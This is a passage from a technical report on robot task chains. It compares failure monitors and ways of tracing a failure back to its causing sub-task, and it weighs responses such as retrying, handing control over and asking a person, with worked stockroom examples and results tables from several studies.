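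The prediction uses the planned movements. When the team replaced them with movements from another run of the same task, balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665. The prediction covers only one movement for OpenVLA and ten for the other policies, which is about half a second in the LIBERO simulator.

Liu and colleagues measure timing with a score that gives a caught failure less credit the later the alarm comes:

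$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i\ \text{caught}}\left(1-\frac{t_i}{T_i}\right)+\frac{N_{\text{quiet}}}{N_{\text{succ}}}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of the alarm, $T_i$ the length of the run, $N_{\text{fail}}$ and $N_{\text{succ}}$ the numbers of failed and successful runs, and $N_{\text{quiet}}$ the number of successful runs without an alarm. A failure caught 30% of the way through a run earns 0.70, and one caught at 95% earns 0.05. They also report balanced accuracy and the average alarm time, with missed failures counted as the full length of the run. The rates below are derived from these three numbers and are averages over five false-alarm targets from 5% to 25%.

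| Monitor and policy | Failures caught | Good runs with a false alarm | Average alarm time for caught failures, share of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP, OpenVLA | 81% | 27% | 17% |
| FIPER, OpenVLA | 69% | 7% | 73% |
| ReAP, π0 | 78% | 5% | 22% |
| Diff-DAgger, π0 | 99% | 93% | 16% |
| ReAP, π0.5 | 86% | 29% | 19% |
| ReAP, Fast-WAM | 66% | 11% | 39% |

With OpenVLA, FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy than ReAP (0.808 against 0.770), but its alarms came nearly three-quarters of the way through the run. Diff-DAgger, which uses a measure of the policy's uncertainty, raised the earliest alarms because it flagged almost every run, including successful ones. ReAP is a more useful compromise between accuracy and early warning than either.

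Its false-alarm rates with OpenVLA and π0.5 are nearly double the average target of 15%. Two thresholds with a 15% rate each can together produce false alarms on up to 30% of good runs, because their false alarms add up, as they do along a task chain. To keep the total at 15%, an engineer would have to calibrate each threshold at 7.5%, and the monitor would then catch fewer failures or catch them later.

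Liu and colleagues' main measures compare the time of an alarm with the length of the run, not with the moment of failure, so an alarm 17% of the way through may still be too late. In a run with a 30-second limit, that alarm would come at about 5 seconds, just after the missed grasp. In real-robot tests on three tasks, with 40 runs each, ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 0.804. For folding a cloth, a version of SAFE had a slightly better time-weighted score than ReAP. The alarms did not change what the robot did, so the tests don't show how many of these runs an earlier stop would have saved.

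In a task chain, the engineer can gain lead time more easily by checking the previous handoff. The docking offset check described earlier comes at least 4 seconds before the gripper closes, but it catches only failures that begin at the dock, so the grasp still needs its own monitor to catch the others.

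## Can the record show which sub-task caused a failure?

The record can often show which sub-task caused a failure if it describes the state of the robot and its surroundings at each handoff. Reviewers who work from such records usually agree on the cause, and robots have overcome failures after software traced them to an earlier sub-task. Confidence figures are weaker evidence, because the sub-task with the lowest confidence may have started from a bad state that an earlier one caused. Six recent studies traced failures with evidence such as videos, positions and end checks, but none tested whether confidence figures help.

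### Symptom, lowest confidence and cause

One failure in the stockroom can involve three sub-tasks. Suppose the robot docks 8 cm to the side of its mark, twice what the arm can correct for. A trolley blocks the shelf marker, so the software checks the dock against the robot's own position estimate, which is wrong, and accepts it. The camera finds the right box, but the arm grips a similar one beside it. The weight sensor detects a load, and the robot delivers the wrong item. In this example, the robot records its confidence but does not act on it.

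| Sub-task | Confidence at the start | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the shelf | 0.99 | success |
| Dock in front of it | 0.93 | success |
| Find the item | 0.97 | success |
| Grasp it | 0.41 | success |
| Carry it to the packing table | 0.98 | success |
| Place it | 0.95 | failure: wrong barcode |

The failure becomes visible at the packing table and confidence is lowest at the grasp, but the cause is at the dock. An engineer who looked only at the results would start with the placing step. One who looked for the lowest confidence would blame the grasp and might collect hundreds of new grasping demonstrations, which would do little good because the arm was reaching from the wrong place.

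*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* assigns each failed run one cause, the earliest error that the robot never repairs. If the base stops in a bad position and never corrects it, and a later grasp misses because the object is out of reach, the cause is the base position. If the robot fails a grasp, then succeeds on a retry and misplaces the object, the cause is the placement. Reviewers counted an error as repaired if the robot completed the affected sub-task within its next three attempts. They also ruled out as causes any errors that it corrected later in the run.

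Without the second half of the rule, an engineer would blame many harmless errors. In the hospital runs of Jena and colleagues, 189 commands from the AI models to the robot failed, but only 13 runs failed. If each failed run had one cause, at least 176 of the failed commands did not cause a run to fail.

### Walking back through the handoffs

To find the cause, the engineer starts at the sub-task where the failure became visible and checks whether its start condition really held. If it did, the error arose inside that sub-task. Otherwise, the engineer repeats the check on the sub-task that should have produced the condition. These checks need evidence other than the robot's own success reports. In the wrong-box case, tracing the failure to its cause takes three steps.

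| Sub-task | Start condition | Evidence | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The right item is in the gripper | The packer's barcode scan | No |
| Grasp | The base is within 4 cm of the mark | A still image from the end of the docking, which shows the shelf edge | No, it was 8 cm off |
| Dock | The shelf marker is in view and less than 1 m away | The camera image from the start of the docking | Yes |

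The search for the cause ends at docking, which started in a good state and ended in a bad one. It skips carrying because carrying can't change which item the robot holds, and it skips finding because that sub-task only had to identify the right box and did so.

The engineer has to ask which sub-task was responsible for meeting each condition. The robot was not within 4 cm of its mark when docking began, but docking is supposed to close that gap. Without asking this, the engineer would trace the failure back to the drive and blame it, even though the drive left the robot where it was supposed to.

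Two weak checks let the error reach the packing table. The docking software accepted a position estimate while the marker was hidden, and the weight sensor couldn't distinguish one box from another. A barcode reader on the gripper would have detected the wrong item before the robot drove off, but the robot would still have picked it up. Rejecting a dock whenever the marker is hidden would fix the cause.

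This procedure needs a written start and end condition for every sub-task. If a condition is missing, the procedure can stall, because the sub-task fails even though every listed condition appears to be met.

### Five ways to break a handoff

DeepInsight II, Li and colleagues' system, automates the search and allows for missing conditions. The chain in which their robot greets a person and presents a car has six handoffs. The software finds the handoff where a run failed, then compares the reported and reconstructed states, as described earlier. Fixed rules check positions and controller states, and an AI model assesses the images. The software then assigns one of five labels, each with its own repair.

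| Label | Evidence | Repair | Failures, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination error | The earlier skill reported success, but its end condition did not hold | Change the rule that ends the skill | 1 |
| Handoff-condition violation | The end condition held, but a start condition of the next skill did not | Add the missing condition to the handoff | 3 |
| Contract gap | Both skills reported success and every written condition held, but the chain still failed | Write down the omitted condition, if there is one | 3 |
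| Skill-internal execution | The handoff was sound, and the failure arose inside the next skill | Improve that skill | 1 |
| Execution-time invariant lapse | A condition held at the start but stopped holding midway, for example because the person walked away | Check the condition continuously | 1 |

The software did not label the tenth failure because there was too little evidence. In the stockroom, the bad dock is a termination error because the docking software reported success when the robot was outside its limits.

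Eight of the ten failures occurred at two handoffs, four between driving and the greeting and four between driving and the presentation. At both, the robot must stop in a position that suits the next skill, as a robot must when docking before a grasp. In all four presentation failures, the robot had passed the entry check. The software labelled three of them as contract gaps. It labelled the fourth as a fault inside the presentation skill because the recording showed that skill breaking down midway.

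The labels' accuracy is mostly unknown. Li and colleagues report how often the software agreed with people only for eight runs on a physical robot. It agreed about the outcome of all eight, and about the faulty handoff in two of the three that failed or only partly succeeded. In another run, a person interrupted the robot in the middle of a skill, where the chain has no handoff and therefore no conditions to test.

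In one of the physical failures, the robot's position estimate drifted. Driving and greeting both reported success, but the software detected that a start condition of the greeting did not hold, based on data from 39.3 to 49.1 seconds. Li and colleagues could establish only that the drift was between 10 and 20 cm. In simulation, the robot had 20 cm of slack for its final correction, so the drift used up at least half of it.

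### When a stricter check does not help

A contract gap can arise because someone left out a condition or because the robot can't move precisely enough to meet the stated conditions. Li and colleagues separate the two causes by comparing the smallest step the robot can take with the width of the region from which the next skill works. The table shows how many runs ended inside that region when the robot was allowed no corrective steps, up to one, or up to five.

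| Handoff | Width of the region | Smallest step | No corrections | One correction | Five corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to greeting | 40 cm | 20 cm | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Driving to presentation | 30 cm | 20 cm | 6 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The slack is the width of the region minus one step. The greeting has 20 cm of slack, so one correction usually puts the robot in a suitable place, and adding the missing heading check repaired that handoff. The presentation has only 10 cm of slack, about as much as the robot's movement error, so the success of each correction depends partly on luck, and adding another written condition would not change that. If the region were narrower than one step, the robot could not reliably correct its position.

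In the stockroom, the grasp works from a region 8 cm wide, 4 cm on each side of the mark. If the base can't shift sideways by less than 5 cm, only 3 cm of slack remains, and a typical movement error of 2 cm uses up most of it. A tighter docking check would then cause more retries without many more good docks. Finer base control or an arm that can correct for more than 4 cm would help more. The engineer can see this only if the record includes both the commanded and the measured movement for each docking attempt.

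### Do reviewers agree on the cause?

Three people reading the same record usually name the same cause, at least in simulation. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* first ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, three times on each of the 81 failed runs to suggest where the failure began. Human reviewers then checked the suggestions against the video, the planner's decisions and the recorded states. To test consistency, three reviewers independently sorted 30 of the failures into planning, navigation and base positioning, or manipulation, and all three agreed on 26.

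Some of this agreement would occur by chance, and Fleiss' kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often two reviewers agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how common each category is. Here they are about 0.91 and 0.38, which gives a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team repeated the test on failures from several versions of the system, using 11 narrower categories, such as an empty grasp or an object dropped on the way. The reviewers did not know which version each failure came from. They all agreed on 24 of 30 failures, with a kappa of 0.79, and most disagreements were between similar categories.

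The reviewers' agreement doesn't prove the labels are correct, because all three used the same rule and evidence. They also had the simulator's exact object positions, which nobody has for a real stockroom.

The effect of the repairs is better evidence. The team added fixes aimed at the causes it had found and reran the same 100 starting arrangements. Failures from poor base positioning fell from 11 to 1, misaligned or empty grasps from 10 to 3, and wrong placement targets from 9 to 0. The labels therefore identified faults that the team could repair. Many of the remaining failures came late in the chain, for example when the robot dropped an object while carrying it.

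Such late failures become easier to see after a repair because the rule assigns each run only its earliest cause. If the stockroom robot docks badly and also has a loose grip, the run counts only against docking, and the loose grip appears in the counts once docking improves. The engineer therefore has to count again after each repair.

### A report after each sub-task

In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that reports on each sub-task helped an AI agent identify faulty earlier steps. The agent, which in this part of the study was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, wrote a program to control a robot, received a report on test runs and rewrote the program. The team compared reports that covered only the end of the run, each movement of the robot, or each skill, meaning a step with its own purpose,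 such as locating an object. The table shows success rates, in percent, on arrangements that the agent had not seen.

| Report | Hang a wrench | Pack syringes | Mesh gears | Insert a USB-C plug | Route a cable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 3 |
| End of run | 7 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Each movement | 45 | 55 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Each skill | 90 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 27 | 52 |

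The wrench task resembles the bad dock. The robot missed because its program had the wrong position for the ring on the wrench before the arm reached for it. When the agent received a report on only the end of the run, it kept rewriting the reach. The skill reports showed the wrong estimate because they included the values each step returned and the changes in the scene. The movement reports left out steps in which the robot only looks. Agents with more detailed reports also made repairs further back from the point of failure.

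In the syringe task, by contrast, the agent did best when given only the end of the run. A syringe lying across the opening of the disposal box already shows what went wrong. When the symptom and the cause are in the same place, extra detail adds little and may distract the agent.

The differences between individual tasks are less certain than the percentages make them look. A program for the gears or the plug usually solved either all ten test arrangements or none, so the score mostly reflects how many programs worked. The scoring rules for the syringes and gears also changed during the study, so the gap between 80% and 70% for the gears means little.

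Success also depended on how the report described positions. The average success rate was 30% with room coordinates, 40% with the same positions given relative to the objects, and 52% when the parts that matter, such as the ring of the wrench, were also marked. For the wrench alone, the rates were 25%, 63% and 90%. The agent could have calculated the relative positions from the room coordinates, but it often failed to do so. This is another reason for the stockroom record to include the docking offset from the shelf marker as well as the two map positions.

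The result also depends on which model reads the report. In another part of the study, where agents could also use skills written by experts, Claude Opus 5 rose from 45% to 74% after two rounds of the same kind of report, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose only from 43% to 48%.

### Changing the suspected cause

Tracing a failure back through the record identifies a suspected step. Changing that step and running the chain again is a stronger test of whether it caused the failure. *ReTrace* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a real robot arm controlled directly by a general-purpose AI model. After each attempt, the same model reviews the images, robot states and commands, looks for an earlier decision that may have caused the trouble, and proposes corrections. Each correction changes a single factor, and the software limits how many can be tried at once. After the next attempt,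 the model compares the two recordings at the same stage and classes each correction as effective, ineffective or uncertain.

In one task, the robot had to pick up a plug, turn it and insert it. It grasped, lifted and turned the plug successfully, but its grip left the wrist camera lower than the plug's prongs, where it could hit something during insertion. The model traced the problem to the grasp and tilted the gripper by 0.5 radians (about 29°) before the next grasp. This helped but was not enough, so it increased the tilt to 0.9 radians (about 52°), and the third attempt succeeded. A success check on the grasp alone would have passed all three attempts.

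The software saves what it learns as written guidance for later attempts. The table shows successes in ten trials on the plug task and on a second task, in which the robot must hold a scoop at its balance point to pour out a ball.

| Model controlling the arm | Plug, without guidance | Plug, with guidance | Ball, without guidance | Ball, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
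| GPT-6 Sol, very high reasoning effort | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Without the guidance, Astra managed only one plug in ten and two balls in ten at high reasoning effort, the setting that produced the guidance. The guidance clearly helped, but the improvement does not measure how often the model found the true cause of a failure. Yu and colleagues did not compare their method with one that always corrects the step where the trouble appears, and the guidance can also include useful habits unrelated to any failure.

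Engineers can run the same kind of test before anything fails. In the stockroom, they could place the robot 0, 4 and 8 cm from its mark and have it try 50 grasps from each position, with the same items each time. Jena and colleagues designed a similar test for the links in their hospital chores. A scripted robot completes the earlier sub-task, and the tester then shifts the result, such as a parked trolley, in up to eight directions within the permitted range. They have tested only 1 of the 40 links so far.

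### Missing facts and faulty software

Some causes don't show up in the position data. In one hospital chore, a card names the forceps that the surgeon wants to keep. The card is visible only in the first picture of the first sub-task, and in the second sub-task the robot has to take the other forceps. The software doesn't resend old pictures to the AI model, so the model has this information later only if it wrote down what the card said. All six runs passed the first sub-task. Three failed the second, and in two of those the robot took the forceps named on the card.

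The failure probably happened because the model did not write down the name or did not use its note. An engineer who compared only positions at this handoff would find nothing wrong. The backward walk still works if "the robot knows which forceps to leave" is a written start condition and the record includes the model's notes. The stockroom has a similar link if a packer tells the robot at the start of an order to leave the damaged box on the shelf.

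Engineers also need to know which software module failed. *NovaPlan* (Fu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that generates short videos of the next step, picks a plausible one and copies its motion. The paper sorts the robot's failures over ten trials of each task by module.

| Module | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Tracking objects in three dimensions | 20.0% |
| Estimating depth | 12.9% |
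| Calibrating the hand in the video | 6.7% |
| Choosing and carrying out a grasp | 5.9% |
| Choosing a video | 1.2% |
| Checking the result of a step | 1.2% |

The rates add up to 47.9%, so they can't be shares of all failures. They suggest that geometry is the weak part of the system and that a better depth sensor would help more than a better planner, but they don't show in which sub-tasks the errors caused failures. When the robot sorted blocks into cups, most remaining failures came from depth errors at one tight-fitting cup, while all ten searches for an object hidden in a drawer succeeded.

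A record therefore needs one field for the sub-task and another for the software component at fault. The wrong box in the stockroom would then count as both a "dock" failure and a "localisation" failure. If most docking failures were also recorded under "localisation", the engineer would check the position estimate before changing how the robot drives.

### Counting over many runs

A single failed run may not show which sub-task caused the failure, but an engineer with thousands of sub-task entries can estimate how much each earlier sub-task contributes. In the stockroom, one dock in seven ends off-centre, and 40% of the grasps that follow fail, compared with 5% after a centred dock.

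| Dock before the grasp | Grasps | Failed grasps | Expected failures if the dock had been good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the mark | 807 | 40 | 40 |
| Off-centre | 134 | 54 | 7 |
| Total | 941 | 94 | 47 |

Off-centre docks account for about 47 of the 94 failures. If every dock were good, the success rate of the whole chain would rise from 80.5% to about 85%. For a single failed grasp after an off-centre dock, the chance that the dock made the difference is

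$$\frac{0.40 - 0.05}{0.40} = 87.5\%.$$

The calculation assumes that an off-centre dock never helps a grasp and that the grasps in the two groups are otherwise alike. The second assumption fails if, for example, heavy items sit on a low shelf where docking is also harder, because the items' weight then causes some of the extra failures. To avoid this, the engineer can compare grasps of the same item from the same shelf, or shift the base on purpose as described above.

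Some operators record only whether each run succeeded, not whether each sub-task did. Software can still look for the moment of failure by assuming that a failed run contains at least one bad moment and a successful run contains none. In this approach, called multiple-instance learning, a model scores every moment, and the highest score becomes the score of the run. Training raises that score for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones.

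This approach tends to find symptoms rather than causes, because failures are easier to recognise after they happen. An off-centre dock is only a weak sign of failure, since 80 of the 134 grasps that follow it succeed. The model would therefore learn to score it lower than the empty gripper it can lead to. An engineer could use such a model to find the right part of a long video and then look earlier for the cause.

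### Confidence as evidence of the cause

None of these six studies tests whether confidence telemetry can locate the cause of a failure. They rely mainly on videos, robot and object positions, end conditions and the values that each step returned. Reports on each skill were successful, so a confidence figure for each sub-task would plausibly help too, but Chen and colleagues did not include any.

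Even when confidence is perfectly calibrated, its largest drop may not be at the sub-task that caused the failure. Suppose the robot correctly measures that it has docked off-centre, and its chance of completing the chain falls from 84% to 56%, as in the earlier example. It then finds the item, which raises the chance to 57%, and misses the grasp, which lowers it to zero. The largest drop is at the grasp, although the trouble began at the dock. By analogy with the earliest unrepaired error, the engineer should look for the first large drop from which confidence never recovers.

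That rule fails when the robot doesn't detect its own error, as in the run with the hidden marker, where confidence was 0.97 after the bad dock. The timing of a low reading is still a clue. The robot reported 0.41 before the arm moved, so the low figure reflected either the state at the start of the grasp or an unusual item. A figure that started at 0.95 and fell during the reach would suggest a fault in the grasp. The reported position uncertainty could add a similar clue at the dock, but only if it grows with the error, and often it doesn't.

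Researchers could test these ideas in a simulator by planting faults, such as shifting the base after docking, misaligning a camera or weakening the gripper, so that they know the true cause of each failure. One group of reviewers would see the handoff states and end checks, and another would see the same record plus the confidence figures. If the figures raised the share of correctly identified causes from 60% to 80%, an experiment with about 80 failures in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Some planted faults should leave confidence high throughout, because reviewers who trust the figures might do worse on those failures than reviewers who never see them.

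## What should happen when confidence falls, and does it help?

When confidence falls, the machine should choose the response with the lowest expected loss, which may be as simple as docking again. In simulation, returning to an earlier sub-task and briefly handing control to a better policy each raised a robot's success rate from about 89% to 95%. There is much less evidence from real robots or human helpers. No response helps if the machine is confident and wrong, so dangerous movements need a separate check.

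### Eight responses and their limits

| Response | Trouble it can fix | When it is useless or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Too little time to see or brake | The machine is heading for the wrong place |
| Look again, from another angle | Glare, blur or a hidden object | The object isn't there, or the camera arm has no room to move |
| Re-localise from a known landmark | A drifting position estimate | No landmark is in view |
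| Retry | A chance slip | The same cause will make the next attempt fail too |
| Return to an earlier sub-task | A bad state left by that sub-task | The machine can't undo what it has done, such as pouring a liquid |
| Ask a question | A missing fact, such as which box to take | Nobody answers in time |
| Hand control to a person | An unfamiliar situation | The person needs longer to understand the scene than the machine can wait |
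| Stop or land | Danger from further movement | The machine is in the air, holding a load or blocking an exit |

A drone can't simply stop, because a multirotor drains its battery while hovering and a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up. If the inspection drone has 7 minutes of battery left, needs 4 to fly home and keeps 1 in reserve, it can wait 2 minutes for an operator's answer before it has to leave. Hovering is also a poor response when the position estimate is doubtful, because the drone needs that estimate to stay in place. This is why PX4's failsafe includes landing and descending.

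A ground robot can stop, but stopping may leave it worse off if it is holding something. When it holds a heavy box at arm's length, its motors have to keep supporting the weight. If an emergency stop cuts the power, some arms sag and some grippers open. It is usually safer to lower the box onto the nearest surface before stopping. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of ways to check a machine's movements before it makes them, warns that stopping, calling a person and switching to a backup controller each depend on their own conditions. An engineer therefore has to choose and test a fallback for each sub-task, not one for the whole chain.

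### When to intervene

Let $q$ be the chance that the task fails if the machine carries on, $C$ the cost of a failure and $c$ the cost of intervening. Carrying on costs $qC$ on average. If the intervention always rescues the task, it costs $c$. The machine should therefore intervene when

$$qC > c, \quad \text{or equivalently when confidence is below } 1 - \frac{c}{C}.$$

If a failure costs 100 minutes and an intervention costs 5, the threshold is 95% confidence.

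The rule works only if the confidence is calibrated. Suppose a robot reports 97% confidence when its true chance of success is 80%. At 97%, carrying on would lose an average of 3 minutes, less than the 5 minutes it takes to get help, so the robot never asks. It actually loses an average of 20 minutes per task. Underconfidence also wastes time, though less in this example. A robot that reports 90% when the truth is 99% always asks for help, spending 5 minutes to avoid an average loss of 1.

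Real interventions sometimes fail, and they can spoil a run that was going well. If an intervention rescues a share $r$ of the runs that would have failed and ruins a share $h$ of the others, the machine should intervene when

$$\left(qr - (1-q)h\right)C > c.$$

With the same costs, if intervening rescues 80% of failing runs ($r$) and ruins 2% of good ones ($h$), the confidence threshold for intervening falls from 95% to about 91.5%. Estimating $r$ and $h$ requires a log of what happened after each intervention.

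The best response depends on how long it takes, how likely it is to fail, and how serious a failure would be. In the stockroom, suppose the robot has docked off to one side and its grasp confidence is 0.60. Docking again takes 10 seconds and brings the chance of a failed grasp back to the average of 10%. Having a worker pick the item takes 90 seconds and fails 2% of the time. Missing a cardboard box loses 3 minutes, and breaking a glass jar loses 30. The table gives the expected time lost with each choice.

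| Response | Cardboard box | Glass jar |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 72 s | 720 s |
| Dock again | 28 s | 190 s |
| Call a worker | 94 s | 126 s |

The robot should dock again for the box and call a worker for the jar. At a confidence of 0.95, it should carry on with either one. A single alarm threshold that always triggers the same response would lead to the wrong action in some of these cases.

### Returning to an earlier sub-task

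In *CycleVLA*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs to output two extra numbers with each movement, one signalling that the sub-task is over and the other estimating progress from 0 to 1. When progress reaches 0.9, the software sends two camera views and the list of sub-tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which decides whether the robot should continue or return to the earliest sub-task that would restore what is missing. If the robot has dropped an object, for example, it goes back to the grasp.

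The arm goes back by replaying its recorded movements in reverse. This does not put the objects back, so the policy has to retry with the scene as it is now. For the retry, the software samples eight plans and picks the one closest on average to the others. Policies that learn from successful demonstrations tend to produce similar plans when they are doing the right thing, so the most typical plan is probably a good choice.

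The table shows the average success rate on LIBERO's four suites for the version built on an OpenVLA variant.

| What the software does | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Carries on, with no failure check | 89.3% |
| Ends the run whenever GPT-5.2 predicts a failure | 79.7% |
| Goes back and retries with a randomly chosen plan | 92.5% |
| Goes back and retries with the most typical plan | 95.3% |
| Picks the most typical plan at the start and at each handoff, with no failure check | 96.9% |

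The same failure predictions from GPT-5.2 lowered the success rate by almost 10 points when they ended the run and raised it by 6 when they led to a retry. The drop suggests that the model predicted failure in about one in nine runs that would have succeeded. Ma and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the model's tendency to confirm what the question suggests. False alarms do little harm when the robot only repeats a step.

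In the last row, choosing better plans throughout slightly outperformed detecting failures and going back, which challenges the whole approach. However, choosing better plans took about 2.2 times as much computing time as the main method.

Going back helped most on the long tasks, where success rose from 84.4% to 93.6%. This fits the idea that errors build up from one sub-task to the next. A version built on π0.5 outperformed the ordinary π0.5 by 21 points in scenes with changes such as new lighting or camera positions. Some of that gain may come from training on separate sub-tasks rather than from the correction.

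A real robot arm attempted three tasks, such as hanging a teapot on a peg, 15 times each. It succeeded in 36 of 45 trials without correction and 41 of 45 with it, a difference that chance could explain. In a harder test, a person spoiled one sub-task in every trial, for example by swapping a grape for an eggplant under the gripper, and the robot still completed about 80% of the trials. The person acted just before the software was due to check for failures, so the test doesn't show how the robot would handle an error between checks, such as dropping a box halfway down the aisle.

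Going back requires the robot to be able to reverse its movements, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. An arm above a table usually can. A mobile robot backing out of an aisle may be blocked by a trolley someone has parked behind it, so it has to plan a new route instead of replaying the old one.

### Known failures and unfamiliar situations

A robot can choose its response more precisely if it knows what kind of problem it has. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, built a classifier for a four-legged Spot robot that reads gauges on industrial sites. They trained two models to predict the next video frame, one on successful inspections and one on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. A large prediction error means the video is unfamiliar to that model, and conformal prediction sets the error threshold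 for each model.

| Video is familiar to | Classification | Response on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The success model only | Success | Wait for the command to go to the next gauge |
| The failure model only | Known failure | Note the gauge and return to it after the round |
| Neither model | Anomaly, such as glare or blur | For a blurry, distant gauge, zoom in and check again |

If a video is familiar to both models, the rule gives no classification.

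With the best settings, the classifier correctly identified 41 of 45 successes, 34 of 37 known failures and 48 of 53 anomalies. The team compared seven scores and three threshold levels on these same videos, so the accuracy would probably be lower on new ones. At a slightly higher threshold, the classifier correctly identified only 34 successes and 41 anomalies.

The classifier often recognised the outcome a few seconds before a human observer did, but on the robot each classification took about three minutes, mostly because the models ran on a remote computer. That delay is acceptable for reading a gauge but too long to catch a slipping box. In the stockroom, a fast version could send the robot back to the dock for a known problem, such as an off-centre stop, and call a worker only for a problem neither model had seen.

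### Asking a person

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, which lets a robot ask a question when an instruction is ambiguous. A language model proposes a list of next actions, and conformal prediction sets the minimum probability an action needs to stay on the list. If more than one remains, the robot asks. Suppose a packer requests "the small box" and there are two. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.48 and 0.45 and the minimum is 0.20, both stay on the list and the robot asks which one to take.

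KnowNo completed tasks at the chosen rate with 10 to 24% less human help than methods without a guarantee. The guarantee assumes that people answer correctly. If the robot asks in 30% of orders and one answer in ten is wrong, the success rate can fall 3 points below the guaranteed level. The robot also asks only about which action to take, so KnowNo would not detect that the gripper was about to miss the chosen box.

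*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) looks for signs of trouble in the movements themselves. For each token that π0-FAST outputs, the software calculates four measures of uncertainty, including the entropy of the alternatives. A small network uses the whole sequence to predict whether the robot should move or ask for help. The team trained one version on labels for every step, with an expert marking those that made no progress, and another only on whether each run succeeded. They tested both on recorded runs, alongside a simpler method that sets a conformal threshold on the entropy.

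| Method | Requests per successful run | Requests per failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on entropy | 0.46 | 1.72 |
| Network trained on step labels | 0.71 | 7.06 |
| Network trained on run outcomes | 0.12 | 1.57 |

In 100 runs with 10 failures, the network trained on step labels would request help about 64 times during successful runs, compared with 11 for the version trained on outcomes. The network trained on step labels requested help earlier in failed runs, which leaves more time to help. Some requests in successful runs may be reasonable, because a robot can waste a few steps and recover, but a worker would still have to answer them. The recordings can't show how many failures a worker's help would have prevented.

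### The cost of each rescued run

Huang and colleagues tested how much their familiarity score helps when it triggers a handover, using 300 simulated runs of π0.5 on ten tasks. In the runs with the lowest confidence, a better policy took over for up to four short sequences of movements, then returned control to π0.5. The table compares this with handovers at a fixed time and in randomly chosen runs.

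| Runs chosen by | Handovers | Successes, of 300 | Handovers per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handovers | 0 | 266 | |
| Low confidence | 30 | 284 | 1.7 |
| Low confidence | 60 | 283 | 3.5 |
| Low confidence | 90 | 276 | 9 |
| Fixed time | 27 | 273 | 3.9 |
| Fixed time | 82 | 282 | 5.1 |
| Random choice | 27 | 269 | 9 |
| Every run | 300 | 277 | 27 |

The first 30 handovers were the most useful, and further handovers brought no gain. If the other 270 runs ended as they had before, at least 18 of the 30 chosen runs (60%) would have failed without help, compared with 11% of all runs. Counting 5 minutes for each handover and 100 for each failure, as earlier in this report, 30 handovers would save 1,650 minutes overall, 90 would save 550, and a handover in every run would lose 400.

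The fall from 284 successes to 276 could be chance. Taking over in the middle of a good run could also do harm, since the better policy has to start from a state that π0.5 created, and π0.5 then has to continue from the state the better policy leaves. The better policy succeeded in 97.7% of runs when it worked alone from the start, but in only 92.3% when every run included handovers.

Operators should expect a smaller benefit than these results suggest. The software chose the runs after seeing each full recording, but a working robot has to decide partway through. The helper was also another policy that was always available, whereas a person would have to stop other work and understand the scene. An automatic helper is still realistic, because a company could keep a larger model ready to take over. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) proposes this kind of escalation, triggered by a small probe on a weak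 policy's activations.

### One operator for many robots

When one person supervises a fleet, the cost of asking includes the time spent waiting for that person. Suppose each robot asks for help once every two hours and each request takes 5 minutes to handle. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary widely, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{u}{1-u} \times 5 \text{ minutes},$$

where $u$ is the share of the time that the operator is busy. The table adds the wait to the 5 minutes of handling and applies the decision rule, with a failure still costing 100 minutes.

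| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait | Cost of asking | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25% | 1.7 min | 6.7 min | 93% |
| 12 | 50% | 5 min | 10 min | 90% |
| 18 | 75% | 15 min | 20 min | 80% |
| 21 | 87.5% | 35 min | 40 min | 60% |

With 24 robots, the operator would be busy all the time and the queue would keep growing. A fixed threshold of 95% therefore makes sense for a small fleet but not for a large one. If the robots ask less often as the queue grows, the waits will be shorter than those in the table.

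The drone with 2 minutes to spare can't wait in this queue. Even with 12 machines, there is a 50% chance that the operator is busy when the drone requests help. It needs priority over ground robots and a default action, such as flying home, if the operator doesn't answer.

Operators may also ignore alarms, especially if most of them are false, as can happen along a task chain. Suppose a sensitive monitor catches 16 of every 20 failures, but it raises so many false alarms that the operator dismisses half of its alarms. Only 8 failures then get attention. If a stricter monitor catches only 11 failures but the operator answers 95% of its alarms, about 10 get attention.

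The evidence on attention in these sources comes from cars. Or cites the US investigation of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, involving a self-driving Uber test car. Investigators found that inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less closely when it usually works, contributed to the crash. Complacency could be at least as serious a problem for a fleet operator, who has to divide attention between many machines. The crash doesn't show how often warehouse workers ignore alarms, but an operator could measure this by logging the response to each one.

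### Confidently wrong machines

The strongest objection to all these responses is that a confident but wrong machine never triggers them. In the earlier example, the robot that reported 97% confidence never asked for help, although it failed one time in five. In Or's terms, this is a silent failure, because the machine keeps running normally while it acts on a false picture of the world. Poor calibration is one cause, but a wrong map or a drifting sensor can also leave confidence high.

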